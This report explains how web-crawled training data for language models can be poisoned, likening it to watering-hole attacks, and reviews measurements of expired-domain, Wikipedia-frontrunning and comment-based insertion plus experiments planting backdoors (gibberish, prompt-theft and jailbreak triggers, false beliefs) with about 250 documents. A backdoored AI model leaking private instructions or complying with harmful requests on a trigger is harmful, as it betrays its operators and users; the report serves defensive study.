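# Vetting AI training data and the risk of watering-hole attacks through poisoned datasets

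## How models get their training data, and what a watering-hole attack on it is

A large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, learns to produce text by predicting the next word in an enormous number of examples. The text, images or code it learns from are called its training corpus. A corpus can hold trillions of tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), more than any staff could read, and in the openly documented cases most of it comes from public web pages. Anyone can put up a web page, and many pages let strangers write on them. An attacker may therefore be able to change a model without breaking into the company that trains it, by leaving harmful material where the company will collect it. Security researchers call this data poisoning. If many companies collect from the same place, one contaminated source can reach all of them, much as a watering-hole attack reaches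 the people who visit a compromised website.

### From web page to model

A website's owner controls what appears on its pages. If a page of hiking advice has a comment section, for example, the owner decides whether strangers may comment, whether they must log in first, and whether a moderator removes spam. The owner can also ask crawlers, the programs that copy pages automatically, to stay away.

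Some developers run their own crawlers, but many datasets start from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that regularly copies a large part of the web and publishes the copies. Its crawler stores a page as the server sends it, before any scripts run. This affects where on a page an attacker can plant text. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) found that reader comments generally appear in the stored text, but automated advertisements do not, because they load by script.

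Whoever builds the dataset or the model usually handles everything after the crawl, and few developers describe that work in full. The Allen Institute for AI is an exception. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes each stage in the making of a family of models, and the team released the data. The team began with 104 Common Crawl copies, which together held 252.6 billion documents. Software removed the page code and kept the text. Rules then dropped pages from blocklisted addresses, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repetition, and pages that did not seem to be in English, leaving 38.8 billion documents. Next the team removed exact copies, near-copies and long passages that recurred across pages, which left 9.7 billion. It kept the most recently crawled version from each group of near-copies, so a slightly altered later copy could in principle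 displace the original. Finally, a small classifier scored every document by its resemblance to a collection of explanations and chat conversations, and the team drew more heavily on documents that scored high.

The final corpus contained about 3.15 billion web documents, roughly one in eighty of those at the start. If the hiking page was among them, it had passed tests of length, language, originality and style. No step tested whether the advice was sound or who had written it. Graf and colleagues point out that current pipelines mostly evaluate a document as a whole and do not separate the page owner's text from a stranger's comment.

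The developer then pretrains the model on the finished corpus. This is the first and largest stage of training, and for Olmo 3 it covered up to 5.9 trillion tokens, 76% of them from Common Crawl. Fine-tuning comes later and uses far fewer examples to shape how the model behaves, for instance by teaching it to answer a question instead of adding another one. The developer chooses these examples but does not always write them. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes that developers may deliberately collect fine-tuning data from a large number of people, which gives outsiders a second way to tamper with the training data.

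A contaminated page can enter many training datasets if they share a source. Graf and colleagues report that Common Crawl supplied 97% of the documents available for Olmo 3's corpus and 100% of those for two other well-known open datasets, DCLM and FineWeb. Datasets also build on one another. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes a public dataset of 15 trillion tokens built from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. *GneissWeb* (2025) starts from that dataset, and *FineWeb2* (2025) applies FineWeb's first processing steps to the non-English pages in the same archive. A page that passed FineWeb's filters would also reach GneissWeb unless a later filter removed it.

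Developers often get such datasets from a dataset hub, a platform such as Hugging Face where people publish and download datasets and models. The downloads come in three forms, and developers have to trust someone different for each form.

A dataset published as files is a fixed set of documents that the publisher has stored. The user trusts the publisher, and also trusts that the account belongs to that publisher. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) warns of attackers who use trusted names or credentials in dataset repositories and modify the data already there.

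A periodic snapshot is a copy of a changing source that a curator makes and publishes at intervals. Wikipedia and Common Crawl both publish such snapshots. Each snapshot includes whatever is on a page when it is copied, so an attacker can poison the data by making a malicious edit just beforehand. This attack is called frontrunning poisoning.

When a dataset is a list of links, the publisher supplies web addresses and descriptions, and the user downloads the content. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of LAION-5B, which lists five billion image addresses with captions. Storage costs, privacy and copyright discourage publishers from distributing the images themselves. But a user may later download different content from an address than the publisher saw there. Causing this deliberately is called split-view poisoning.

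### What poisoning does to a model

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training examples to change what a model learns. Its intent distinguishes it from ordinary errors on the web. Carlini and colleagues note that large models cope well with random mistakes, but a tiny amount of adversarial data can be enough to produce an error the attacker chose. The intuition is that poisoned examples all push the model toward the same error, while random mistakes push it in many directions.

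As a toy example, suppose a program learns to sort restaurant reviews into favourable and unfavourable from 10,000 labelled examples. An attacker adds 100 scathing reviews that each contain the phrase "copper kettle" and carry the label "favourable". The other words in those reviews suggest the opposite label, so the phrase is the best predictor of their label, and the program learns to rely on it. The program still sorts ordinary reviews correctly, but it labels a scathing review that contains "copper kettle" as favourable. This dormant behaviour is called a backdoor, and the phrase that activates it is called the trigger.

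The same attacker could instead have made the program useless by attaching wrong labels to a large part of the reviews, or made it favour a single restaurant by mislabelling only that restaurant's reviews. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022) divides these aims into indiscriminate, targeted and backdoor poisoning, and NIST uses much the same division.

Poisoning attacks differ in how easily a developer would notice them. General damage to a model tends to show up in ordinary accuracy tests, and causing it by the crude method of mislabeling examples may require poisoning a large percentage of them. An attack that changes the model's behavior on one subject leaves the overall score almost untouched, and NIST calls such attacks "notoriously challenging to defend against". A backdoor passes any test that doesn't include its trigger.

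A targeted attack on a language model can look like marketing. Graf and colleagues wrote short questions and answers that recommended Citroën over Renault, or Boeing over Airbus, for various stated reasons, and mixed them into pretraining data. The attack had no trigger and was meant to make the model more likely to favor one company whenever both came up. A backdoor can do more damage. NIST describes one in which a particular word or phrase acts as a universal jailbreak, making the model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse.

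Data poisoning predates chatbots. NIST dates the first known attack to 2006, against a system that used network traffic to derive signatures for recognising computer worms. Fake traffic made it derive the wrong signatures. Spam filters were another early target. Nelson and colleagues wrote spam containing long runs of words from legitimate mail. A filter trained on it learned to associate those words with spam and began to block legitimate messages. Both attacks aimed to make the system perform worse overall.

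Gu and colleagues introduced the backdoor attack in 2017 with BadNets. They added a small patch to some of an image classifier's training images and changed the labels of those images. The trained classifier then assigned any image with the patch to the class they had chosen. *Wild Patterns*, a survey of the field from the same year, pointed out that many developers were training on the same large open datasets and raised the possibility of someone poisoning these "reservoirs".

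### The watering hole

That worry had a close precedent in attacks on people's computers. For years the standard way into a chosen organisation was spear phishing, which means emailing a particular person an infected attachment or link. Virus Bulletin's *From spear phishing to watering holes* (2012) points out that this only works if the recipient clicks, and that someone who expects to be a target may well delete the message. Attackers can instead compromise a website that the target already visits. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *The VOHO campaign*, the security company RSA coined the phrase "water holing" for this in July 2012, after the predator that waits for its prey at a water hole.

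The campaign RSA was describing shows how a watering-hole attack works. According to Krebs on Security (2012), the attackers broke into the sites of a Massachusetts bank, a Maryland county government, Radio Free Europe and some others. The pages looked normal, but hidden code redirected each visitor's browser to a curling club's site, where more code tried to exploit a flaw in Windows or, in a later phase, in Java. RSA counted 32,160 redirected machines from 731 organisations, of which 3,934 (12%) downloaded the exploit.

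Poisoned training data repeats the pattern with different parts:

| Part | Attack on website visitors | Attack on training data |
|---|---|---|
| Habitual site | A website the target group already uses | Common Crawl, a Wikipedia snapshot, a popular dataset on a hub, or the pages that feed them |
| Visitor | A person with a browser | A crawler, or a developer downloading a dataset |
| Payload | Malicious software | Examples that teach the model something; sometimes software as well |
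| Delay before harm | Often very short | Until someone has collected the data, trained a model and put it to use |

In a watering-hole attack on training data, as in an ordinary one, the attacker waits for the target to come. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes outsiders who put corrupted data on the web and wait for bots to pick it up. The wait is much longer than in an ordinary attack. Olmo 3, a model from late 2025, was trained on a copy of Wikipedia with a cutoff of March 2023, so an edit made shortly before the cutoff could have taken more than two years to reach a user. A backdoor then stays inactive until somebody enters the trigger.

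Poisoning training data differs from a conventional watering-hole attack in several ways, mostly to the attacker's disadvantage. The attackers in the 2012 campaign chose websites that would reach particular organisations, whereas someone who poisons the open web rarely knows who will train on it, or when. Link lists and scheduled snapshots are partial exceptions because the attacker can look up which pages the dataset will draw on, but not who will use it.

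Delivery is also far less certain. For a planted comment to enter a corpus, the page must accept it, the crawler and text extractor must preserve it, and the filters must let the document through. Graf and colleagues multiplied estimates for these conditions and got a 0.13% chance of inclusion, or about one success for every 770 pages tried. They simulated the comments and tested one public filtering pipeline, so the figure may not carry over to a commercial laboratory's crawl, but a poisoner would still have to plant comments on many pages.

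The payload may also fade when a model is fine-tuned on clean data. In the Citroën-and-Boeing experiment, the models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) kept under 15% of the shift in brand preference after this fine-tuning, while the smallest model kept about 40%. However, these models are tiny by current standards, and the experiment tested a mild brand preference rather than a backdoor. NIST cites other work in which backdoors survived both fine-tuning and additional safety training.

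Poisoned training data is harder to clean up than a hacked website, which favours the attacker. Once the owner of a hacked website cleans it, later visitors are safe. But if a poisoned page is cleaned, the poisoned content remains in any snapshots that already contain it, and a model trained on them may need retraining from scratch.

### Two payloads, two kinds of vetting

The 2012 attackers delivered software, but a poisoned dataset usually delivers a learned payload, which is harm caused by what the model learns from the examples. The file may contain only text, so a virus scanner would find nothing in it. A dataset can also carry a code payload, which is software that runs when somebody loads or processes the dataset. A code payload is much closer to the original watering hole because it threatens the developer's own computers immediately, without anyone having to train or use a model.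 NIST says that AI systems are software and inherit the weaknesses of the software supply chain, including reliance on third-party components. According to NIST, scanning helps with some of those weaknesses, but detecting a model that has learned something malicious requires new methods.

Data vetting, in the security sense, means checking where data came from, whether anyone has altered it and what it contains, before training on it. Data's provenance is the record of its origin, owners and processing. An integrity check compares a file with the one originally recorded, usually through a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. This check can detect that a file was replaced, but not that the original was already poisoned.

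Most of the filtering in the Olmo 3 pipeline was meant to keep documents that look useful for training, not to catch poisoned ones, and what it dropped was mostly harmless. The rules that removed 84.6% of the documents caught very short pages, repetitive pages and pages in Polish or Korean, and probably hardly any of these were written to manipulate a language model.

Passing a filter is also weak evidence that data is safe. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined the output of Poison Fountain, a service that opponents of AI use to feed crawlers text and code that read normally but are wrong. Of its code samples, 66.5% contained invented facts, misused functions or broken logic. A public filtering pipeline for code accepted 93.6% of the samples, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. The researchers also tested the output of a crawler tarpit, a tool that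 traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. Only 16.4% of it passed filtering at first, but 91.9% passed after they added a full stop to the end of each paragraph.

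## Measurements of how attackers can get content into public datasets

Most research on data poisoning assumes an attacker who can already change the training data, and studies the damage that follows. In 2023 Carlini and colleagues pointed to hundreds of papers that do this, and examined whether an outsider can get anything into a dataset in the first place. They measured two ways to do so, buying expired web domains and editing Wikipedia just before someone copies it. In July 2026 Graf and colleagues measured a third, posting comments on ordinary web pages. Neither team poisoned a public dataset. Carlini's team bought domains that returned no images and studied old edit histories, and Graf's team planted comments in private copies of pages, so their results are estimates of what an attacker could have done.

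### Buying expired domains

A dataset made of links depends on the websites behind it, and website owners only rent their domain names. If an owner stops paying, anyone can take over the name and decide what every address on that domain returns, including addresses that a dataset has listed for years. Split-view poisoning through expired domains works this way. The attacker controls the images but not the captions, because the dataset's maintainers store the captions in the list itself. The attacker does not need to know when anyone will download the dataset, because every download after the purchase collects the new content. People who downloaded it earlier keep the old content.

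Carlini and colleagues measured how much of a dataset was for sale by looking up the domains in ten image datasets in May and August 2022. They classed a domain as expired if every lookup failed, and as buyable if a registrar also offered it for sale. They left out names that squatters had already bought for resale, since those are slow and expensive to obtain. Then they calculated how many images an attacker could buy with a given budget by starting with the domains with the most images per dollar.

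At July 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which list 408 million and 747 million captioned images. That comes to about 41,000 images in LAION-400M and 75,000 in COYO-700M. The team used 0.01% as a yardstick because earlier training experiments had often succeeded with about that share. A budget of $1,000 went further:

| Dataset | Released | Images on expired domains | Images buyable for $1,000 |
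|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 3.70% | at least 0.17% |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% |

Older lists have generally lost more of their domains, but new lists can contain expired domains too. When COYO-700M came out on 30 August 2022, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that an attacker could have bought for under $1,000. Its makers had taken almost a year to collect the links, and some of the early ones had lapsed by then.

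Buying an expired domain helps an attacker only if people are still downloading the dataset, so the team bought six expired domains from each dataset (the three that hosted the most images and three chosen at random) and logged incoming requests. Their server answered each image request with a "not found" error, which download tools skip over.

The server received about 15 million requests a month, many of them from search engines and other crawlers that were not trying to download the dataset. To separate out the real downloads, the team counted an internet address only if it met two conditions. It had to request at least 90% of the links that the team controlled in a dataset, including one on each of the six domains, and at least half of its requests had to be for links in that dataset. For CC-3M, this rule reduced the count from 2,401 internet addresses a month to 64. Across all the datasets,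 the team counted more than 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned.

The rule probably undercounts downloads, because it misses anyone who spread a download over several machines or fetched only part of a list. The billion-image LAION lists had few complete downloads because people mostly use them to build smaller datasets. Two other signs suggest that the counted downloads were real. The requests tended to follow the random order of the dataset's list, which an unrelated crawler would be unlikely to do. Also, 77% of the traffic carried an identifying label that img2dataset, the most popular tool for downloading such lists, sends by default. The logs do not show whether anyone trained a model on the downloaded data, or whether the purpose was a commercial product or coursework.

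Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already used the attack. They searched for domains that had changed hands since a dataset's release and now returned different images. In CC-3M, where they could compare against the original images, they found one such domain among those with more than ten images. It belonged to a squatter whose server answered every image request with an advertisement. A stricter comparison, which flags any change to a file, produced two more candidates, but in both cases the original owner had let the registration lapse and then recovered it.

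LAION-400M was harder to search because nobody had kept the original files, so the team had to compare numerical summaries of what each picture showed. By August 2022, the summaries had changed for 183 million pictures, and 4.2 million of the dataset's 5.6 million domains hosted at least one of those pictures. Websites resize, replace and delete pictures all the time, so a changed picture is very weak evidence of an attack. The team examined a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changed pictures, and none looked malicious. An attacker could have escaped detection by using a domain outside the sample, or by altering pictures so slightly that their summaries hardly changed. A large attack of this kind on either dataset before late 2022 seems unlikely, but the search could easily have missed a small one.

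The paper's reviewers also objected that the attack works only where standard integrity protection is missing, so it exposes no flaw in any established defence. Carlini and colleagues accepted this description but replied that the protection was missing from every large dataset of the previous decade. They compared the attack with SQL injection, a technique for inserting commands into a website's database. Programmers have long known how to prevent it, but it still works on sites that have not taken those precautions. The team's survey supports the comparison, since it found that PubFig and FaceScrub published hashes of their images but almost all the download scripts people used for them ignored the hashes.

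### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

Anyone can edit most Wikipedia articles, but editors usually undo vandalism quickly, often within minutes, so a malicious edit made at a random moment will probably be gone before anyone copies the page. Frontrunning poisoning depends on the attacker knowing when the page will be copied.

In 2022, the timing of Wikipedia snapshots was easy to predict. The Wikimedia Foundation made snapshots of English Wikipedia on the 1st and 20th of each month and published their progress as they ran. Each snapshot took nearly a day. The software went through the articles in a fixed order and at almost the same pace every time, so the timing of one snapshot was a good guide to the next. Carlini and colleagues could usually predict when the software would reach a given article to within about 30 minutes, with roughly another 30 minutes of uncertainty about when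 it had actually reached it.

The researchers then estimated how long a bad edit lasts. They considered it unethical to vandalise Wikipedia themselves, so they used 18 months of its edit history to time how quickly editors had undone earlier changes. About 32% of the reversions came more than an hour after the edit.

An edit can miss the snapshot by coming too late, after the software has copied the article, or too early, so that an editor undoes it first. For each article, the team calculated

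chance of success = (1 if the edit comes before the copy, otherwise 0) × (chance that nobody undoes it before the copy)

and averaged the results over all articles. With the best choice of lead time, the average was 6.5%. This is much lower than the 32% because the team resolved its uncertainty against the attacker. It knew only a range for the time at which the software had copied each article. It counted an edit as late if it fell after the start of that range, and assumed that editors had until the end of the range to remove it.

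Carlini and colleagues say that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's documents, but this assumes one well-timed edit to every article. They acknowledge that edit rate limits and IP address bans would stop an attacker long before that. The figure is more useful as an estimate of the chance that a single timed edit succeeds, about one in fifteen. That estimate may be too high because the team chose the lead time with hindsight, or too low because it allows only one attempt per article, while a determined attacker could restore the edit after each reversion. The reversion times also come only from edits that somebody undid, so they exclude subtle falsehoods that no editor noticed, which would have a better chance of success than ordinary vandalism.

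The team repeated the calculation for 35 other language editions. The success rate ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%, and 22 of the editions were easier to poison than the English one. Smaller editions take less time to copy and change less between snapshots, which makes the timing more predictable. The lowest rates are weak evidence of safety, because in editions with few edits, such as Slovak and Slovenian, the team could establish the copying times only loosely, and its cautious method then produced very low estimates. Models for languages other than English also tend to rely more on Wikipedia. The multilingual version of BERT, an influential early language model, was trained entirely on Wikipedia in 104 languages.

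### What has changed since 2023

Some of these openings are now harder to exploit. The maintainers of six of the ten datasets, including LAION-400M and the three lists that make up LAION-5B, began publishing a hash of every image after Carlini and colleagues contacted them. LAION, the German non-profit behind these lists, withdrew LAION-5B in December 2023 after a Stanford researcher found links in it to child sexual abuse images. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with 5.5 billion links. LAION (2024) says it computed hashes for the original images in early 2023 because of the poisoning study, and that users who check their downloads against these hashes will keep only the images that match. The new version is still a list of links, each with a hash, according to heise online's *RE-LAION-5B*.

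The protection therefore depends on whether the user makes the comparison. Carlini and colleagues added this check to img2dataset as an option. According to a 2024 copy of its user guide, the tool calculates a hash for every image by default but compares it with the published one only if the user asks. As of April 2025, Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, dated the last change to the tool's code to August 2024. The developers may have changed the default since then. Users have a reason to leave the check off, because it rejects every image that a website has merely resized or recompressed.

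LAION's *Questions, answered* says that the organisation cannot act on past releases that circulate as torrents, so anyone who finds an early copy gets the links without the later protection. Carlini and colleagues also checked MMC4, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC, three web-scale datasets that appeared in 2023 after the first version of their paper, and found that none provided hashes for its linked images. Datasets of links continue to appear. LAION's *News & releases* announces a 13-million-hour video dataset, and LAION says that its datasets contain only descriptions and links, never the media. Any such list without hashes has the same weakness that LAION-400M had in 2022.

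Wikimedia acknowledged the frontrunning problem before the paper came out, and it has since rebuilt much of its snapshot system. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026) describes a January 2026 decision to publish a new series of files, drop the mid-month snapshot and retire most of the old files that contain page text. By August 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation's download page, *Wikimedia Downloads*, directed users to the new files.

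The change removes one of the two monthly opportunities, and it probably breaks the timing method from 2022. According to a progress report from the Wikimedia Foundation, the new files draw on a table of the current version of every page, which the software updates daily. An attacker can no longer rely on the articles being copied in a known order over the course of a day. But a bad edit that is live when the table updates could presumably still reach the published file. Carlini and colleagues had recommended copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back while editors review it. Wikimedia's engineers listed neither among the changes, and they recommended the new files for being more stable. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* (2025) describes the checksums that come with the files, but these do not help against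 an edit that was in the file from the start.

Part of the old system remains. In the discussion of the January decision, an engineer wrote that the Wikimedia Foundation had no plan to remove its combined file of articles, an obvious choice for training on encyclopedia text. Developers can also use Wikimedia Enterprise, the foundation's commercial service, which offers a ready-made English and French dataset for machine learning and updated it in May 2026. The 6.5% estimate applies to the 2022 procedure, so researchers would have to measure the success rate again for the newer routes.

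### Comments on ordinary web pages

Wikipedia makes up a smaller share of some newer training corpora. It supplied over 75% of the words that BERT learned from, 1.5% of the Pile, a widely used text corpus from 2020, and only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the corpus behind the Olmo 3 models. An attacker who could add content to the rest of the web could target far more training data, and Graf and colleagues set out to measure whether attackers could do this through public comments. They assumed an attacker who has an ordinary web user's access and automated posting software, but does not know which pages a developer will collect.

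Their method, HalfLife, breaks the path into a training corpus into three steps and estimates the chance of passing each one:

inclusion probability = P(the page takes comments) × P(the comment survives copying and text extraction) × P(the document survives filtering)

Each probability after the first applies only to pages that have passed the earlier steps.

For the first step, the team scanned 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl snapshot and found comments on 3.4% of them. For the second, they took stored pages with comments, replaced the comments with short questions and answers of about 37 words, and ran the software that Dolma 3's makers had used to turn web pages into plain text. The planted text appeared in the output in 71.9% of cases. They also posted comments on their own test websites to check that a real comment's text would appear in a stored page. For the last step, they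 applied Dolma 3's filters, and 5.5% of the documents passed.

| Step | Share that passes | Left from 1,000,000 crawled pages |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Text extraction keeps the comment | 71.9% | about 24,400 |
| General rules on length, repetition, symbols and blocked addresses | 28.8% | about 7,000 |
| English-language filter | 40.4% | about 2,800 |
| Quality classifier | 47.1% | about 1,300 |

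Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. Graf and colleagues give 0.15% in their introduction and do not explain the difference, which is small compared with the other uncertainties in the estimate.

An attack is still possible when the inclusion probability is low if the attacker can try enough pages. To get *n* poisoned documents into a corpus, the attacker would have to try about *n*/*p* pages, where *p* is the inclusion probability. Graf and colleagues use a target of 250 documents because Souly and colleagues found in training experiments that this many could plant a backdoor. At an inclusion probability of 0.13%, that means trying roughly 190,000 pages, most of which would have no comment section. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting.

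They also point out that 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's 0.067% share of Dolma 3. This comparison is rough. It assumes the attacker tries every page in the crawl, and one who tries a hundredth of the pages gets about a hundredth of the result. It also counts a few dozen words on someone else's page the same as a whole encyclopedia article. On the other hand, the 0.13% is a share of all crawled pages, whereas Wikipedia's 0.067% is a share of the documents left after filtering. Because the filters discard most of the crawl, the same poisoned documents would make up a larger share of the finished corpus.

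A fairer comparison is between a single comment and a single edit. A comment already on a page has about a 4% chance (0.719 × 0.055) of reaching the corpus. In 2022, a well-timed edit to English Wikipedia had a 6.5% chance of entering the snapshot, before any filtering by the developer. These chances are surprisingly close, but comments have the advantage that attackers can leave them in so many places.

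The 3.4% is probably the least reliable number in the calculation, because it counts pages where the team detected comments, whether or not a stranger's software could post one there. In a larger count, the team found 372,883 pages with comments, of which only 84,429, or 23%, let people post without creating an account. If an attacker could use only those pages, and those pages passed the later steps at the same rate as the others, the inclusion probability would fall to about 0.03%, or one page in 3,300. Reaching the target of 250 documents would then take around 820,000 attempts. However, an attacker could create accounts with some extra effort.

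A page with an open form may still have a spam filter that outsiders can't see. Graf and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate could therefore be too high. HalfLife also has no term for the chance that a moderator deletes the comment before the crawler's next visit, or that the crawler never comes back. Including these chances would lower the estimate further.

The filters removed about 94% of the documents that reached them, but not by recognising the planted text. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for pages with planted ones, a difference the team did not consider significant. In one test, a comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia passed every filter. The filters judge each document as a whole, so whether a comment gets through seems to depend mostly on the page around it.

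A further experiment fits this explanation. The team had OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1 rewrite planted comments over several rounds, telling it which earlier versions had passed. The comments contained false claims, smears against public figures or misleading statements about which company had built a model. Rewriting did not significantly improve the comments' survival, so an attacker apparently gains little by tailoring the wording to these filters. However, some kinds of planted text do not survive if the developer has a language model rewrite the documents before training.

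### Why advertisements did not work

Graf and colleagues tested online advertising with the same method and found that it did not work as a way to get content into public datasets. Advertising seems like an easier way to put text on other people's websites because an advertiser can buy space on thousands of them through an automated exchange, and the site owners never approve the individual advertisement.

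The team looked at more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages from Common Crawl, which stores pages before scripts can load the advertisements. Of these slots, 92.9% held only an empty placeholder, a few held image banners, and none held a text advertisement.

Some crawlers run a page's scripts, as a browser would, so the team revisited 10,000 of the pages with one of these. Most of the ad slots now filled, but 76% of them filled with a frame from another website. Browsers isolate such frames from the surrounding page for security, so the crawler did not collect the advertisement's text. Another 5.6% of the slots contained readable text, but no advertiser had written any of it. About two-thirds of it was topic suggestions that Google shows when it has no advertisement to place, and the rest was stray program code.

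The result covers only advertisements that an exchange places automatically. The team left out sponsored articles, affiliate links and banners that a site sells directly, because the site's owner has a say in what appears. A sponsored article is ordinary page text and should reach a crawler, but an attacker would have to get each one past a publisher, which is hard to do on thousands of sites.

### Intent, real campaigns and private filters

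All these measurements concern the opportunity to insert content, which people with very different aims can use. The squatter who replaced the pictures on a CC-3M domain with an advertisement changed what future users of the dataset would download, most likely without having heard of the dataset. A Wikipedia vandal's joke enters a snapshot if it is live when the snapshot is taken, just as a deliberate poisoner's edit would. Someone who praises one car maker over another in a comment may be running a campaign or may just prefer that maker's cars. To establish intent, an investigator needs other evidence, such as the same text on many unrelated sites or a link between the accounts that posted it.

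These studies also can't be used to estimate how often attacks happen. Carlini and colleagues searched two of their ten datasets for one type of attack and did not look for frontrunning in past Wikipedia snapshots. Graf and colleagues counted places where a person could leave a comment but did not check existing comments for signs of manipulation. The 4% and 6.5% success rates are per attempt, so they don't measure how many attempts are made.

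The largest gap concerns commercial laboratories, whose crawlers and filters may differ from the public ones that Graf and colleagues tested. Stripping out comments before training would reduce the inclusion probability to almost nothing, while a company that keeps pages in many languages would not use the English filter, which removed 60% of the documents that reached it in the test. Attackers lack information about these companies too. By contrast, anyone can test an attack against Dolma 3's filters, because its makers published them. Graf and colleagues warn that this openness could make open-data models easier targets, but they did not measure how much an attacker would gain from it.

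## Training experiments on how much poisoned data changes a model

Poisoned content in a training corpus helps an attacker only if it changes the model. To measure how much is needed, researchers add a known amount of poisoned data to their own copy of a corpus, train a model on it and compare the result with a model trained on clean data. Earlier studies of pretraining reported this amount as a share of the corpus. Newer experiments suggest that the success of a backdoor depends much more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the corpus.

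### A fixed share of the corpus

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) simulated an attacker who controlled 0.1% of the pretraining tokens. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. They then used unpoisoned data to turn the models into chatbots, first through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates good answers, and then through direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which it learns to favour the better of two answers. The poison consisted of made-up chat transcripts in formats that differed from the one the finished chatbots used, because a real attacker would not know that format.

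The team tried four attacks, and three of them left a measurable effect after both stages:

- **Gibberish.** When a prompt contained the trigger, some of the poisoned models answered with nonsense every time. Without the trigger, their answers were as coherent as those of clean models.
- **Prompt theft.** The trigger made the model repeat the text it had been given, which could include a company's private instructions. In models with more than a billion parameters, this leaked more text than a well-known handwritten attack did on clean models.
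- **False beliefs.** This attack had no trigger. The poison favoured one side in 50 product comparisons and 50 factual ones, such as whether California is larger than Texas (it is not). The models shifted towards the attacker's answers, even on questions worded differently from those in the poison.
- **Jailbreaking.** The trigger should have made the model comply with harmful requests, but the team found no consistent rise in unsafe answers after fine-tuning. The trigger often made the output incoherent instead. The researchers suspected that their models, which had seen only about 5% of the full corpus, were too weak to learn a coherent harmful answer.

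Zhang and colleagues argued that an attacker could feasibly poison 0.1% of the training data. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the corpus they sampled from, and Carlini's team had estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of Wikipedia, which would be roughly 0.27% of that corpus. This figure assumes a well-timed edit to every article, and it varies with Wikipedia's share of the corpus. Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of Dolma 3, so the same attack would poison only about 0.004% of its documents.

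The team also tried smaller shares of poisoned data for the gibberish attack, and it still clearly worked at 0.001%. But every model was trained on 100 billion tokens, so 0.001% always meant one million poisoned tokens. The results therefore don't show whether the attack needs 0.001% of the corpus or one million tokens regardless of corpus size.

### A near-constant number of documents

Whether an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the training data or a fixed number of documents matters because developers usually train larger models on more data. A common guideline, from Hoffmann and colleagues, is about 20 tokens per parameter. If the attacker needs a fixed share, the number of poisoned documents required grows with the model, so the largest models are the safest. If a fixed number is enough, the largest models have no such protection, and their bigger datasets give the attacker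 more places to plant the documents.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the training data. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, for eight combinations of model size and amount of data. They trained each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents placed at random positions in the data, using three random seeds for each, for a total of 72 models.

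The attack again aimed to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. To test a model, the researchers had it continue 300 pieces of text, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model, so gibberish scores high. The researchers counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

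The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, and perplexity rose by more than 200 by the end of training. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model, but the same 250 documents worked on both. The backdoor also appeared at a similar point in training across model sizes, after a similar number of poisoned documents.

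A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. For the largest model, the poisoning rate is

250 × 1,680 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%.

The same arithmetic gives the number of such documents that an attacker would need under the older assumption:

| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents in a 0.1% share |
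|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

The team tried only three doses, which limits the support for the word "near-constant" in the paper's title. The threshold lies between 100 and 250 documents, and it could have doubled between the smallest model and the largest without changing any of these outcomes. The experiment rules out a threshold that grows in proportion to the corpus, which would have risen about twentyfold, but not one that grows slowly. The similar timing of the backdoor across model sizes does make a large change unlikely within this range.

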